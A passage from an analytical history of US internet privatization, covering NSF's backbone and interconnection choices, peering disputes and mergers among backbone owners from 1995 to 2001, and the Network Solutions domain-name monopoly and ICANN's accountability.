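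Kapor's position had softened by the March 1992 hearing, where he relied on voluntary cooperation. He compared internet carriers to railways and long-distance telephone companies, which had to cooperate to serve their customers, and asked Congress to support CIX's talks with ANS. By August, EFF was again telling NSF that it had not specified interconnection policies and that it was unclear how NSF would ensure fair treatment without them. These were the findings of a forum that included both telecommunications companies and consumer groups, so support for some kind of policy was fairly broad.

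The contract duty was the only one of the three that NSF could have imposed by itself. It was about to make awards for the access points and the vBNS, and in 1991 it had spent over $7 million on grants to regional networks. It could have required the regional networks to spend those grants only with backbone companies that accepted traffic from all others on equal terms. Any company that wanted the regional networks as customers would then have had a reason to agree, even if it had no NSF award. NSF could easily have justified the condition by citing the 1991 Act's language on competition.

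NSF could not have issued an FCC rule, and it was unclear how much authority existing law gave the FCC. When ANS created its commercial subsidiary in 1991, Kahin said that the regulatory framework did not make clear what public duties the company had. An FCC rule would have lasted longer than NSF's funding, but Kapor feared constant government involvement in disputes between network owners. A voluntary agreement avoided that involvement and required no legal authority, though ANS had already refused CIX's standard terms once.

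A contract duty would have required NSF to decide what "equal terms" meant for networks of very different sizes, and whether a company with a national backbone should carry a small network's traffic free. If NSF had got this wrong, small networks might have relied on other companies' lines instead of building their own, or the large companies might have stayed away. These difficulties called for careful drafting, perhaps with an arbitrator to settle disputes, but they didn't justify leaving the clause out, particularly when NSF was relying on connections between backbones to reduce ANS's advantage as the incumbent.

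### Inouye's public lane

The proposal to reserve capacity came from public broadcasters. *PBS Seeks Space For Education on Electronic Networks* (West, 1994) reported in March 1994 that the public television stations' lobbying arm had drafted a measure to reserve up to 20 percent of new electronic networks for educational programmes, free of charge. Current's *Bills offer reduced rates instead of free capacity on the infohighway* (1994) reported that the main telecommunications bills in Congress had just rejected that approach and offered schools and nonprofits reduced rates.

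Senator Daniel Inouye introduced a broader version in June. Under the bill, as described in *Inouye bill would reserve capacity on infohighway* (Behrens, 1994), telecommunications networks that used public land or radio spectrum would set aside capacity for governments, schools, libraries, public broadcasters and certain nonprofits. The FCC would choose the share, with 20 percent considered appropriate but less allowed. The reserved capacity would count as public property, and a fund would help those groups use it. The FCC could end the reservation on any network where they no longer faced economic or technical barriers.

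About 100 groups supported the bill, Inouye said in the Senate Subcommittee on Communications' *S. 2195, the National Public Telecommunications Infrastructure Act of 1994* (1994). The cable industry's association opposed it in writing, arguing that cable companies already provided channels for public use, that direct subsidies would be more efficient, and that taking private capacity without payment violated the Fifth Amendment. It also objected on free speech grounds because the bill favoured educational messages over entertainment and advertising. Supporters replied that the companies got to use public land in return. They also cited a new Supreme Court decision in which the Court stressed how easily a cable operator could silence other speakers. Lawyers at the Congressional Research Service thought the bill would probably survive a challenge.

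In August the Senate Commerce Committee added a much smaller version to its main telecommunications bill. Current's *Senate trims 'public lane' on infopike* (1994) reported that the committee had cut the maximum to 5 percent, made users pay the extra cost of the capacity they used, and removed state, local and tribal governments from the list of users. It had also exempted cable systems, so the provision covered only networks that nobody was operating yet. The whole bill died in September. Its sponsor, Ernest Hollings, and Gore blamed opposition from the Bell telephone companies, according to the Association of College & Research Libraries.

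Kesan and Shah are therefore wrong that "everybody" summarily dismissed Inouye's idea. Ben Tarnoff's account, in which telecom lobbyists defeated it, is closer, but it omits that the proposal had already lost most of its content and was one provision in a much larger bill when it failed.

Only Congress, not NSF, could have created this obligation, and Inouye introduced his bill four months after NSF had chosen its contractors. The obligation was also awkward to apply to the internet. Its backers were adapting the old practice of reserving broadcast frequencies for education, but a packet network has no fixed channels to set aside. The FCC would have had to decide what counted as a fifth of such a network.

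The cost to network owners would have depended on how busy their lines were. Giving away capacity on a half-empty line costs the owner very little, but on a full line the owner has to turn away paying customers or build more. For schools, free lines would have covered only part of the bill. Carol Fukunaga, a Hawaii state senator, told the subcommittee that her state's education department would need at least $250 million over five years for facilities, equipment, course development, teacher training and staff. The department's annual budget was about $850 million. Inouye's proposed fund might have helped, but the bill didn't say how much money would go into it.

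### The defence of NSF's choices

NSF's defenders credit the redesign with preventing one company from taking over the backbone. *Privatizing the Superhighway* (Levinson 2015), a review of Shane Greenstein's history of the commercial internet, points out that many other countries handed internet access to the state telephone monopoly. According to Greenstein's *Technology Transfer and the Origins of the Commercial Internet*, something similar nearly happened in the United States. IBM tried to manipulate the rules so that it could avoid connecting with others and monopolize the national backbone, but bad publicity and action in Congress stopped it. Angry competitors had meanwhile set up CIX, and NSF copied the idea when it added exchange points to its plan.

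IBM's intentions are hard to establish, and ANS also belonged to MCI and Merit. But the danger of monopoly was real regardless of intent, because ANS already ran the network that most users were on. NSF could have handed the backbone to ANS. Instead it spent several years building a way for other companies to compete, and by Kesan and Shah's own account the process was open and procedurally sound. They judge the result by a higher standard than Greenstein does, under which avoiding monopoly was not enough and small networks also had to be able to compete with large ones.

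Supporters also argue that large private companies could expand the network faster than NSF. Wolff made this case to Gordon Cook in 1994. He admitted that telephone companies might come to dominate and advised care "when you begin to dance with the elephants". But he said they could bring the service to more people more cheaply, and that there were laws against anticompetitive behavior. Cook thought Wolff was listening too much to big companies with expensive technology, and worried that a few giants might stifle the variety that made the internet useful.

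Wolff's confidence in antitrust law is the weakest part of his argument. Those laws apply mainly after a company has done something wrong or proposed a merger, and refusing to connect with a smaller network on its preferred terms is not obviously wrongdoing or a merger. His argument about scale was stronger. Commercial organisations already made up nearly 60 percent of the internet's registered sites by March 1992, according to Kapor, and NSF's research budget could hardly have paid for the growth that followed. In a 2001 paper, Greenstein attributes part of the success to luck, since companies began selling internet access just as the World Wide Web gave the public a reason to buy it. The paper covers firms that sold access to the public, so it offers little evidence about competition between backbones.

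Scientists who needed more than the market offered could use the vBNS, a separate network that became the first foundation of Internet2, the universities' later high-speed networking project. NSF also made grants directly to institutions for fast connections, which was close to what Wolff had proposed in 1990. According to a later NSF funding notice, 210 universities and research facilities had received these grants. Kapor had asked for a similar division in 1992, with public money going to experimental networks and routine users buying a commercial service. NSF's approach protected research well, but only for people whose work qualified.

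NSF kept no comparable control over the commercial backbones. In April 1995, the month NSF closed NSFNET, Harvard network consultant Scott Bradner told a trade newspaper that the companies would manage the internet through self-interested cooperation. He expected it to "boil down to a few big providers" with agreements between themselves.

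## Peering, mergers and the concentration of backbones, 1995–2001

When NSF shut down its backbone in April 1995, five companies owned the major commercial ones: UUNET, ANS, Sprint, MCI and BBN. In 2000 there were still five large owners, although takeovers had changed most of the names. Kesan and Shah blame NSF for this concentration because it set no performance or interconnection terms for the new exchange points. In *The Digital Handshake*, an FCC staff paper, Kende (2000) concluded that the industry needed no interconnection rules as long as no single owner dominated it.

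### From public exchanges to private links

At first backbone owners exchanged most of their traffic at the public access points. Traffic soon outgrew the shared switches there, and packets arrived late or not at all.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable average for packet loss at the public exchange points. Kesan and Shah cite a 1999 estimate that these points dropped between 10 and 40 percent of the packets passing through them. It came from InterNAP, which sold customers a way around the points and so had a reason to make them look bad. Kende reports a claim that the Washington exchange had at one time lost up to 20 percent, but it came from Intermedia, a backbone company that competed with the exchange's operator, WorldCom. The congestion itself is not in doubt. The U.S. Department of Justice still called the public exchanges "chronically congested" in its 2000 *Complaint* against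 WorldCom and Sprint.

Faster switches would have fixed only part of this, because the large owners' lines to the exchanges were also nearly full. Sprint's backbone ran at 2.5 billion bits per second, but Sprint offered nothing faster than 45 million at the public exchange it operated. WorldCom began charging small networks up to tens of thousands of dollars to keep equipment in one of its exchanges. Both companies presumably had little reason to spend money on improving the public exchanges, because they sold backbone service to networks that stopped relying on them.

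The large backbone owners turned to private peering, in which two companies connect their equipment directly and share the cost of the link. By the late 1990s each of the five largest had at least four private links with each of the others. Kende points out that private peering often made sense regardless of congestion, because traffic between two people in the same city who used different backbones might otherwise have had to travel to another city to pass from one backbone to the other.

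Small networks rarely got private links. They could stay at the public exchanges and accept the delays, or pay a larger company for transit.

### UUNET and the end of free peering

Early in 1997 UUNET, which WorldCom had just acquired, announced that it would stop peering with networks much smaller than itself. Several other large backbone owners followed. UUNET offered to sell the small networks transit instead, starting at $2,000 a month for a line carrying 1.5 million bits per second.

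The company's justification was that small networks were using its lines for free. Suppose a regional network covers only the East Coast and peers with UUNET there. One of its customers requests a web page from a UUNET customer's computer in California. UUNET carries the request west and the page back east, and the regional network pays nothing for either trip.

Even two national networks could have unequal costs. Under the usual practice, called hot-potato routing, each network handed traffic to the other at the nearest exchange, and the other carried it the rest of the way. A web page contains far more data than the request for it, so a network whose customers mostly read pages had to carry more data across the country than one whose customers mostly published them. This may be why two backbone companies refused to peer with Exodus, which hosted websites. One of them was PSI, a founder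 of the Commercial Internet Exchange, whose members had agreed not to charge each other for traffic.

There were reasonable grounds for charging some networks to connect, but they do not explain why WorldCom and Sprint made customers and peers sign agreements not to disclose the terms of their connections, or even that a connection existed. A small network could not tell whether a competitor was getting a better price, and the Department of Justice thought this made it easier for the two companies to charge customers different amounts. Large backbone owners could also end a peering arrangement at short notice. Genuity, which had grown out of BBN, published its peering requirements in September 2000, and UUNET followed in January 2001, but meeting the requirements did not guarantee a connection.

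The requirements were also hard for a newcomer to meet. UUNET, Sprint and Genuity required a minimum volume of traffic from the first day. A new backbone needed customers to generate that traffic, but customers were reluctant to sign up with a backbone that lacked good connections. Level 3, which was building a national fibre network, said MCI, WorldCom and Sprint had all refused to peer with it.

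Reed Hundt, the former FCC chairman, invited the large backbone owners to discuss peering, but none came. Exodus had no more success in the spring of 1999.

Kesan and Shah treat UUNET's announcement as the point at which large owners began to dictate terms. But the European Commission wrote in its *Commission Decision of 28 June 2000*, which explains why it blocked WorldCom's merger with Sprint, that UUNET's attempt to drop existing peers had "ultimately failed". In 2000 UUNET still claimed 75 peers around the world. Most small networks did end up paying for transit, but in 1997 the largest owner apparently could not yet drop peers at will.

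### What each side loses when a link is cut

The table shows how many other people a customer can reach before and after one link between two networks goes down. The first case is the pair of networks from the first section, one with 90 customers and one with 10. The second case is five networks with 20 customers each.

| Customer's network | Reach with the link | Reach without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
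| 90 customers, cut off from the network of 10 | 99 | 89 | 10 |
| 10 customers, cut off from the network of 90 | 99 | 9 | 90 |
| 20 customers, cut off from one of four equals | 99 | 79 | 20 |

In the unequal case, each network's customers lose 900 contacts in total, because one network has ninety customers who lose 10 each and the other has ten who lose 90 each. If no customer could change supplier and every contact were worth the same, the two owners would have about equally good reasons to reconnect.

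The larger owner's advantage comes from customers who can switch networks. Without a link, a customer who moves from the small network to the large one goes from 9 contacts to 90, while one who moves the other way goes from 89 to 10. The larger owner can therefore expect to win customers by refusing to connect, and it gains if their fees exceed what it loses by annoying the 90 it already has. It can also offer to restore the link and charge for it.

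If one of five equal networks refuses to peer with another, both lose business, because their customers can switch to any of the other three, which still reach everybody. Companies of similar size therefore have good reason to peer without payment, and this is the core of Kende's case against regulating them.

The real industry was somewhere between these two cases. The European Commission estimated that if WorldCom and Sprint merged and then let the quality of a link to one of their largest competitors fall by half, the merged company's overall service would get worse by about one percentage point and the competitor's by about seven. Traffic was growing so quickly that the company could degrade the link just by delaying the next upgrade.

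WorldCom and Sprint replied that customers would notice and move to other large backbones whose links were still good. The Commission answered that the merged company could threaten each of those backbones in turn, so customers would feel safest with the merged company. That seems plausible for a company with about half the traffic, but it was a forecast. The Commission admitted that WorldCom and Sprint might each be too small, before a merger, to profit from damaging a competitor's links.

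Companies understood the effect. Less than a year after NSFNET closed, MCI advertised that customers could reach more of the internet through its network than through others. John Sidgmore, who ran UUNET, said a big network was "a huge barrier to entry for competitors".

### How concentrated the backbone was

The best-known figure is that five companies controlled 80 percent of the internet's backbone in 2000. They were WorldCom, Sprint, AT&T, Genuity and the British company Cable & Wireless. Kesan and Shah take the number from *Forbes* and do not say whether it refers to capacity, traffic or revenue. Competition authorities produced more careful estimates that year because they could demand data from the companies.

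| Estimate for 2000 | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies, 80% | "Backbone", with no unit given | *Forbes*, cited by Kesan and Shah |
| Ten companies, 70% | International internet bandwidth | TeleGeography, cited by the European Commission |
| UUNET 37%, Sprint 16% | Traffic of customers of the 15 largest US backbones | U.S. Department of Justice |
| WorldCom 32–36%, Sprint 5–15% | Traffic on 17 top-level networks worldwide | European Commission |

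The Department of Justice said UUNET and Sprint together had at least five times the traffic of the next-largest company. The third, fourth and fifth companies therefore each had at most about 10.6 percent of traffic, and the top five together had at most about 85 percent. The 80 percent figure could be roughly right as a share of traffic, but it shouldn't be quoted as one.

The Commission had to work out market shares indirectly because companies measured traffic in different ways and did not publish the results. To avoid adding together figures that were counted differently, it compared the traffic exchanged by pairs of networks with each network's total. If the traffic between networks A and B makes up 10 percent of A's total and 20 percent of B's, then A must be twice as large as B. The Commission did this for the five largest networks and then assumed that none of the other twelve was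 larger than the smallest of the five. Even if the twelve together had carried twice as much traffic as WorldCom, WorldCom and Sprint combined would still have had about a third of the total.

Prices also suggest that the largest backbone owner had some market power. Kesan and Shah report that UUNET charged $875 per megabit, about double what smaller backbones charged, and call the gap excessive. The Commission found that WorldCom charged 20 to 100 percent more than its competitors without losing its lead. WorldCom and Sprint objected that AT&T's prices were similar.

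Part of the premium that customers paid UUNET was for better service. UUNET promised an average round trip of 85 milliseconds across its North American network. But owners of large backbones could offer better service partly because they had private links that small networks could not get. Without figures on UUNET's costs, nobody can say how much of the premium was for quality and how much UUNET could charge because it was hard to avoid.

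Kesan and Shah attribute the concentration to the lack of an interconnection policy. The dates make this hard to accept in full. Five companies already led the industry in 1995, two years before UUNET's announcement, and almost all the regional networks had chosen MCI or Sprint when they left NSFNET. Later refusals to peer can't have caused that concentration, although they may well have helped preserve it.

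The evidence on preservation is better. The Commission found that Cable & Wireless and AT&T had entered the top group only by buying networks that already belonged to it. A newcomer that succeeded by building its own network would have been strong evidence against Kesan and Shah's argument, but neither they nor the Commission found one.

### Kende's case for leaving peering alone

Kende argued that a company refused free peering was not shut out, since it could buy transit. Transit also gave the buyer more than peering would, since it reached the whole internet and not only one other company's customers. His argument depended on large backbone owners selling transit at a fair price, and he gave two reasons to expect that they would. They wanted the revenue, and each transit customer made a backbone more valuable to its peers, which strengthened its position in peering negotiations. A small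 backbone could start by buying transit, attract customers and later qualify as a peer.

A trade magazine counted 42 national backbones in the United States, and the number had risen steadily since 1995. Four new companies, including Level 3 and Qwest, had built or were building national fibre networks, which made it easier for others to lease capacity. The backbone SAVVIS offered competitive quality even though it had begun by relying entirely on transit. An executive at Digex, a web-hosting company, said that paid connections worked better than free ones at the public exchanges.

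Kende did offer evidence that the industry was competitive, though Kesan and Shah complain that he offered none. His evidence was about whether companies could get started, and he had little on whether they could reach the top. By his own account, only about five of the 42 companies could reach the whole internet without buying transit. The Department of Justice found that such companies had lower costs than those that paid for connections, and that many important customers would not buy from a backbone unless it had direct private links to most of the top group. SAVVIS shows that a transit buyer could provide a good service, but not that one could become a peer.

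Much of the disagreement comes from counting different companies. Greenstein studied the firms that sold internet access to the public, a market that did very well. Entrepreneurs quickly found that the business could be profitable, expanded it to new places and combined it with other services. There were thousands of these firms, though the six largest had 73 percent of the online audience by 2000. An access provider in a small town might face several local competitors and still have to buy transit, directly or through a reseller, from one of a few large backbones.

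Kesan and Shah's evidence about backbones therefore doesn't undermine Greenstein's account of the access market. Kende's 42 companies fall between these two markets, since they include both the top group and many of its customers. The competition authorities counted only the top group and the networks closest to it. They reasoned that if all the large backbones raised transit prices by 5 or 10 percent, a smaller network could avoid the increase only by negotiating separately with a huge number of other networks, which would cost more than paying it.

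Kende also considered new services, such as internet telephone calls and video conferences, that needed guaranteed speed end to end. A large backbone owner might guarantee speed only on its own network, so customers would have to join that network to call each other reliably. UUNET's guarantees already covered only its own network. Kende expected customers to demand connections between networks and thought any split would be temporary. The Department of Justice worried that a merged WorldCom and Sprint would use such services to draw customers away from rivals.

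This disagreement was narrower than it looks, because Kende's argument applied only while several large backbone owners were of comparable size. If one became dominant, he wrote, it could refuse to connect, raise transit prices or let its links to competitors deteriorate, and regulation might then be necessary. He relied on merger review to prevent such dominance, so his case against an interconnection rule depends on how well the merger decisions of 1998 and 2000 did that.

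### The sale of MCI's internet business

WorldCom grew mainly by buying other companies, acquiring more than 60. It acquired UUNET in December 1996 by buying the telephone company MFS for $12.5 billion. MFS had bought UUNET four months earlier and also ran the Washington exchange. In January 1998 WorldCom bought ANS, which had run NSF's backbone, from America Online for about $500 million. The deal included a long-term contract to carry America Online's traffic. By then the European Commission was reviewing WorldCom's plan to buy MCI.

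The telecommunications workers' union CWA, which opposed the merger, put WorldCom and MCI's combined share of the American backbone at over 63 percent in *Merged MCI/WorldCom Would Control Internet, Stifle Competition*. The European Commission's estimate was 45 to 55 percent. By either estimate, the merged company would have been several times larger than Sprint, the next largest, which had 10 to 15 percent. American and European authorities approved the merger in 1998 on condition that MCI first sell its internet business, which Cable & Wireless bought.

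The sale nominally removed the whole overlap, since WorldCom gained no backbone traffic from MCI, but MCI's internet business was hard to separate from the rest of the company. It shared buildings, lines, staff and billing systems with the telephone business, and Cable & Wireless had to rely on its largest competitor for services while moving customers to its own network. The Commission had assumed that two years would be enough for the move, but it later found that such moves took two to four years.

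Cable & Wireless soon took legal action, claiming that it had not received the whole business. WorldCom settled in 2000 for $200 million. According to the Department of Justice, WorldCom also required Cable & Wireless to stop saying in public that nobody could sell off an integrated internet business without weakening it. The Commission found that Cable & Wireless had lost ground since the sale and thought there were probably several causes, including customers' belief that the transfer had been incomplete and the service had got worse.

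The condition still prevented a dominant backbone, but it did not create the strong competitor the authorities had wanted. WorldCom's share of traffic was 30 to 40 percent in 1998 and 32 to 36 percent in 2000, when it might otherwise have had about half. The authorities would probably have done better to require the sale of UUNET, which operated as a separate business. According to Kende, opponents of the merger made roughly this point at the time.

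### WorldCom and Sprint

In October 1999 WorldCom agreed to buy Sprint for $129 billion. The Department of Justice sued in June 2000 to stop the merger. The department measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A market divided equally among ten companies scores 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000.

UUNET's 37 percent contributed 1,369 points and Sprint's 16 percent contributed 256. A merged company with 53 percent would have contributed 2,809, which is 1,184 more than the two did separately. Using unrounded shares, the department calculated a rise of about 1,150, from 1,850 to 3,000. It feared that the market would then "tip", as customers moving to the largest network made the others less attractive and led more customers to move. The case also covered long-distance telephone service, where the merger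 would have cut the number of major companies from three to two.

WorldCom and Sprint offered to sell Sprint's internet business, as MCI had sold its own, but this time the Commission rejected the offer. The buyer would have depended for years on the merged company for equipment space, long-distance lines and support systems, and WorldCom would have learned its competitor's plans as a result. The Commission doubted that anybody could supervise such an arrangement.

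Sprint's earlier statements to the Commission counted against the offer. In 1998, when it was trying to stop WorldCom's merger with MCI, Sprint had said that MCI's internet business was as tightly integrated as its own and that the merged company could damage competitors' connections. Two years later, Sprint denied that a larger merged company could damage those connections.

WorldCom could have offered a cleaner remedy by selling UUNET, which European regulators wanted, according to King (2000) in *WorldCom May Sell Sprint Assets*. InternetNews reported in *Telecom Giants Nix Merger* that WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, would not give it up. On 28 June the Commission blocked the deal. It had never before stopped a merger between two companies from outside the EU, according to CNNfn's *Europe blocks Sprint deal* (2000). The companies formally abandoned the merger in July.

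No court ever decided whether the authorities had understood the market correctly. WorldCom (2000) appealed against the European decision, insisting that the internet business was highly competitive. An EU court annulled the decision in 2004, but only because the companies had already given up the merger in its original form when the Commission ruled (Agence Europe, *Commission was no longer competent to rule out merger project*, 2004). The American case ended when the companies abandoned the merger.

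The two interventions very likely kept one company from carrying more than half of the traffic on the large American backbones. They did not help networks that nobody was trying to buy, such as Level 3, which had complained about peering in both merger cases and still had no right to a connection when the Sprint deal collapsed. The economist Hal Varian had predicted in 1998 that antitrust and regulation would hold the number of large backbones at around four. The Department of Justice later challenged WorldCom's purchase of Intermedia, a much smaller backbone owner, arguing that it would add to WorldCom's lead.

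## The domain name monopoly and its partial repair, 1992–2016

After 1996 the government had no contract covering the commercial backbones, but it kept one for the domain name system. Officials repeated the mistake they had made with ANS by giving an incumbent contractor a valuable commercial right without inviting bids. This time, however, they could use the contract to undo part of the mistake.

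### One authoritative list

People type names such as example.com, but packets travel to numerical addresses, so a computer must look up the number before it can connect. The lookup starts with the name's ending, such as .com or .edu, which is called a top-level domain. The computer queries a root server, a machine that lists all the top-level domains, to find a machine that holds the .com list. That machine then returns the location of the records for example.com, which contain the number.

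NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement from a Commerce Department agency, describes thirteen root servers. The "A" server held the master list and sent changes to the other twelve every day. Network Solutions (NSI), a contractor in Virginia, ran the A server and also kept the lists for .com, .net and .org. Nobody could find a business at a .com address unless it was on the .com list. A new ending such as .web would not work for most people until somebody added it to the root.

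By January 1996, AlterNIC and other competitors were running experimental roots of their own, with endings such as .xxx and .med, but few people could reach them because the software that looks up names came with the official root servers already entered. Kesan and Shah cite an estimate that only 10 percent of systems had changed this setting, nearly all of them to install a newer official list. NTIA also objected to competing roots on technical grounds, since two of them could give the same name to different owners.

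### Fifty dollars a name

NSF took over registration for the non-military internet in the early 1990s and invited bids to run it. Only five organisations responded, according to Xconomy's *The Untold Story of SAIC, Network Solutions* (2009), and nobody foresaw how demand would grow.

The *Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1993) ran from January 1993 to September 1998. NSF would reimburse Network Solutions' costs and pay it a fixed fee. The estimated total was $4.2 million on the cover page and $5.2 million in the funding clause. Network Solutions could not charge users without NSF's approval, and any fees it collected had to go towards the project's costs. At the end, it had to give NSF a report detailed enough for another organisation to reproduce the work, along with its software and data if NSF asked for them.

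The company was registering 400 new names a month in spring 1993 and 2,000 a month by October 1994, according to the National Science Foundation's *The Internet Grows Up* (1995). NSF expected more than 20,000 a month by the end of 1995. Applicants were waiting up to five weeks, and NSF's funding for the service was about to run out.

In March 1995 SAIC, the technology contractor that had sent NSF designs for an access point, bought Network Solutions. Kesan and Shah give the price as $3.9 million, but SAIC's founder, J. Robert Beyster, remembered it as $4.7 million in an interview with Bigelow (2009) for *The Untold Story of SAIC, Network Solutions*. Six months after the purchase, NSF let Network Solutions charge $50 a year for each domain name, with the first two years due upfront.

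The amendment that the National Science Foundation (1995) sent to Network Solutions also replaced the rule that fees must go towards costs. The company could now keep 70 percent of the fees as payment for its services, and the other 30 percent went into a fund for the internet's "intellectual infrastructure". A judge later found the 30 percent to be an illegal tax because Congress had not approved it. The government then argued that Congress had ratified it in a 1998 law.

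NSF had a good reason to charge for domain names, since businesses accounted for 97 percent of demand and a science agency had no obvious duty to buy them addresses. But that doesn't justify the size of the fee. There were 120,000 registered names in September 1995, according to NSF's *A Brief History of NSF and the Internet* (2003). At $50 each, they would bring in $6 million a year. The company's share would be $4.2 million, as much as the original cover page had estimated for the whole agreement, which ran for almost six years.

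Kesan and Shah argue that NSF should have put the right to sell names out to bid. By September 1995 the money was running out, which left little time for bidding. But NSF could have started planning a competition earlier, because the agreement had called for a performance review by the end of 1994, and monthly registrations had already risen fivefold by then.

NSF also kept the power to change the fee, and it reviewed the company's plans and finances every year. It used this power only to end the contribution to the infrastructure fund, which cut the annual price to $35 in April 1998. The company's $35 share stayed the same while the number of names grew from 120,000 to more than 2 million. Network Solutions handled over 90 percent of its business with new customers automatically, so its costs probably grew much more slowly than its income. NSF's failure to reduce the company's share is stronger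 evidence of neglect than the original decision to charge, because NSF could see the growth and the annual reviews gave it a regular chance to respond.

Kesan and Shah put domain name registrations at over a million in 1995, which is too high. Washington Technology's *SAIC Won't Let Go of Network Solutions* (1997) reported a total of 1 million only in October 1997. It also put Network Solutions' 1996 revenue at $18.9 million, almost three times the previous year's.

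In March 2000 VeriSign, an internet security company, agreed to buy Network Solutions for shares worth $21 billion. The price, set near the top of the stock market boom, reflected investors' hopes as much as the monopoly's earnings. Beyster agreed with Bigelow that SAIC had gained roughly $3.5 billion on its purchase of Network Solutions, though much of the value disappeared in the crash that followed.

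### Registry and registrars

Network Solutions was both a registry, which keeps the master list for an ending such as .com, and a registrar, which sells names to the public and sends the entries to the registry. Only the registry's job requires a single company.

Early reform proposals focused on creating more registries. In May 1996, Jon Postel, the computer scientist who had maintained the internet's list of names since graduate school, proposed up to 50 new registries, each with three new domain endings. But a business known to its customers as example.com could not take that address to a registry for .biz. To switch, it would have to change its address on every sign and business card, so the new registries might win new customers without putting much pressure on the price of existing .com names.

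A committee of internet and trademark organizations then proposed seven new domain endings that many registrars could sell. Network Solutions lobbied against the plan, companies hoping to run their own registries disliked it, and the European Commission thought it too American. In July 1997 President Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatize the system in a way that increased competition. The department received more than 430 comments on its first questions and over 650 on a draft.

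The final policy, published by NTIA in June 1998 and known as the White Paper, called for a new private, nonprofit corporation to coordinate names and addresses. It favoured competition among registrars and left the harder question of competing registries to the corporation. NTIA acknowledged that the policy had no legal force, and Congress had never legislated on the domain name system. Officials did have leverage, because their agreement with the contractor was about to expire and the contractor wanted to continue.

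In October 1998, *Amendment 11 to Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1998) required Network Solutions to build a system through which competing registrars could enter names in its registry. Five registrars would test the system before others joined. Network Solutions had to give all registrars the same access as its own sales business, and let customers change registrars without changing their domain names. It also had to keep registry money from subsidising its sales business, and charge registrars no more than its costs plus a reasonable return.

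Two other terms strengthened the government's position. Network Solutions had to hand over copies of its software and data within 30 days, and it could not change the root without written direction from a federal official. In principle, officials could now point the root at another company's copy of the .com list, although a mistake would have cut off a large part of the internet.

The company still resisted. In March 1999, just before the first competitors were due to start, it redirected people looking for the public directory of name holders to its own website and claimed to own the directory. It also said it would keep running the system without government supervision once the agreement ended. The agreement did not say whether it could. Kesan and Shah think this uncertainty won the company better terms, and the settlement supports their view.

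That settlement came in November 1999, in *Amendment 19 to Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1999) and several linked contracts. Network Solutions recognised the new corporation's authority, promised not to set up a competing root and agreed not to sell the registry without the Commerce Department's approval. In return it kept the registry for four years. The government did not require full structural separation, but it offered another four years if the company sold either the registry or the sales business within 18 months.

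| From | Retail price per name per year | Wholesale price to registrars |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Free to the user, paid for by NSF | None |
| September 1995 | $50 | None |
| April 1998 | $35 | None |
| April 1999 | Set by each registrar | At most $9 |
| January 2000 | Set by each registrar | $6 |

*Amendment 13 to Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1999) also required a registrar to pay $10,000 for the software licence and obtain a $100,000 performance bond. These costs kept out hobbyists but not businesses. Once the wholesale price was $6, registrars could compete over $29 of the old $35 price. Within a few years discount registrars were selling .com names for less than $10.

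In 2001, Kesan and Shah saw "no true competition" because every registrar paid the same company a fixed price. They were right about the registry, which Mueller called a regulated monopoly, but too pessimistic about sales. Most of what customers had been paying was for sales, which other companies could handle, so customers could get most of the benefit of competition without a second .com registry.

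The government was less successful at separating ownership. In April 2001 the new corporation agreed to let VeriSign keep both businesses. VeriSign would give up .org and later .net, but it gained a presumptive right to renew its control of .com. Karl Auerbach, a member of the corporation's board, said that "the public lost" and that he would have put all three registries out to bid. VeriSign sold the retail business in 2003 anyway and kept the .com registry.

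### ICANN's accountability

The new corporation was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, or ICANN, which some later proposals for AI governance take as a model. The Commerce Department recognised it in November 1998. Interested groups had held open meetings about its design that summer, but Postel's organisation declined to attend a final meeting and negotiated a draft privately with Network Solutions. Mueller described the result as "two government contractors negotiating in secret".

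ICANN's first directors took office without a public vote and at first met in private. Because ICANN was a private corporation, the Freedom of Information Act and the federal open-meetings law did not apply to it. It had no shareholders or voting members who could remove the board. When it chose seven new domain name endings in November 2000, Michael Froomkin, a law professor, called some of its criteria so arbitrary "as to be almost random". He also argued that the Commerce Department was using ICANN to make policy without following the procedures that bind federal agencies.

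NTIA had answered some of these objections in advance. It expected a private body to adapt faster than a government agency, and wanted that body to manage names and numbers rather than govern the internet. It also refused to exempt the corporation from antitrust law, so that anyone the corporation harmed could sue. These were fair arguments for a private coordinator, but they did not justify letting it meet in secret. ICANN opened its board meetings only after the Commerce Department told it to in July 1999.

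ICANN planned to give nine of its nineteen board seats to representatives of ordinary internet users. Its chairwoman, Esther Dyson, feared "capture by people who don't know what they are doing", while critics feared capture by companies. Users elected five directors in 2000, Auerbach among them, and ICANN abandoned direct elections two years later. Dyson's worry was reasonable, since a small organised group could win an election in which few people voted. But without elections, ICANN depended even more on outside supervision by the Commerce Department, over which people in other countries had no vote.

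NTIA had set 30 September 2000 as the latest date for the government's withdrawal, but the government stayed for another sixteen years. In March 2014 it offered to give up its role if ICANN and its users could agree on a replacement, and ruled out any plan that put governments in charge. ICANN changed its bylaws so that its participating groups could jointly remove directors and reject budgets. Opponents, including Senator Ted Cruz, said the handover would give foreign governments more influence. Four states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the government's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016.

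The Commerce Department kept its separate agreement with VeriSign, which descended from the one NSF had signed in 1993. Since 2012 it had used that agreement to hold the wholesale price of a .com name at $7.85. Registrars competed for customers, but they could still buy .com names only from VeriSign, at that price.

The repair worked because customers could change sellers without losing their names, and because the government still held the contract when Network Solutions wanted to renew it. Officials had no such agreement with UUNET when it tried to end free peering in 1997. But waiting until 1999 to introduce competition was expensive. With 2 million names registered, every $10 of unnecessary charges per name cost customers $20 million a year, and by the time competitors arrived, Network Solutions was strong enough to bargain for long-term control of .com.

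## Access rules for telephone and cable lines, 1980–2005

Network Solutions had to let competing registrars use its .com registry on the same terms as its own sales business. Telephone companies had been under a similar duty since the 1970s, which covered the lines most Americans used to get online in the 1990s. Customers used a modem to dial a local number and connect to an internet service provider (ISP). The ISP had its own modems and computers but reached its customers over a line owned by the telephone company.

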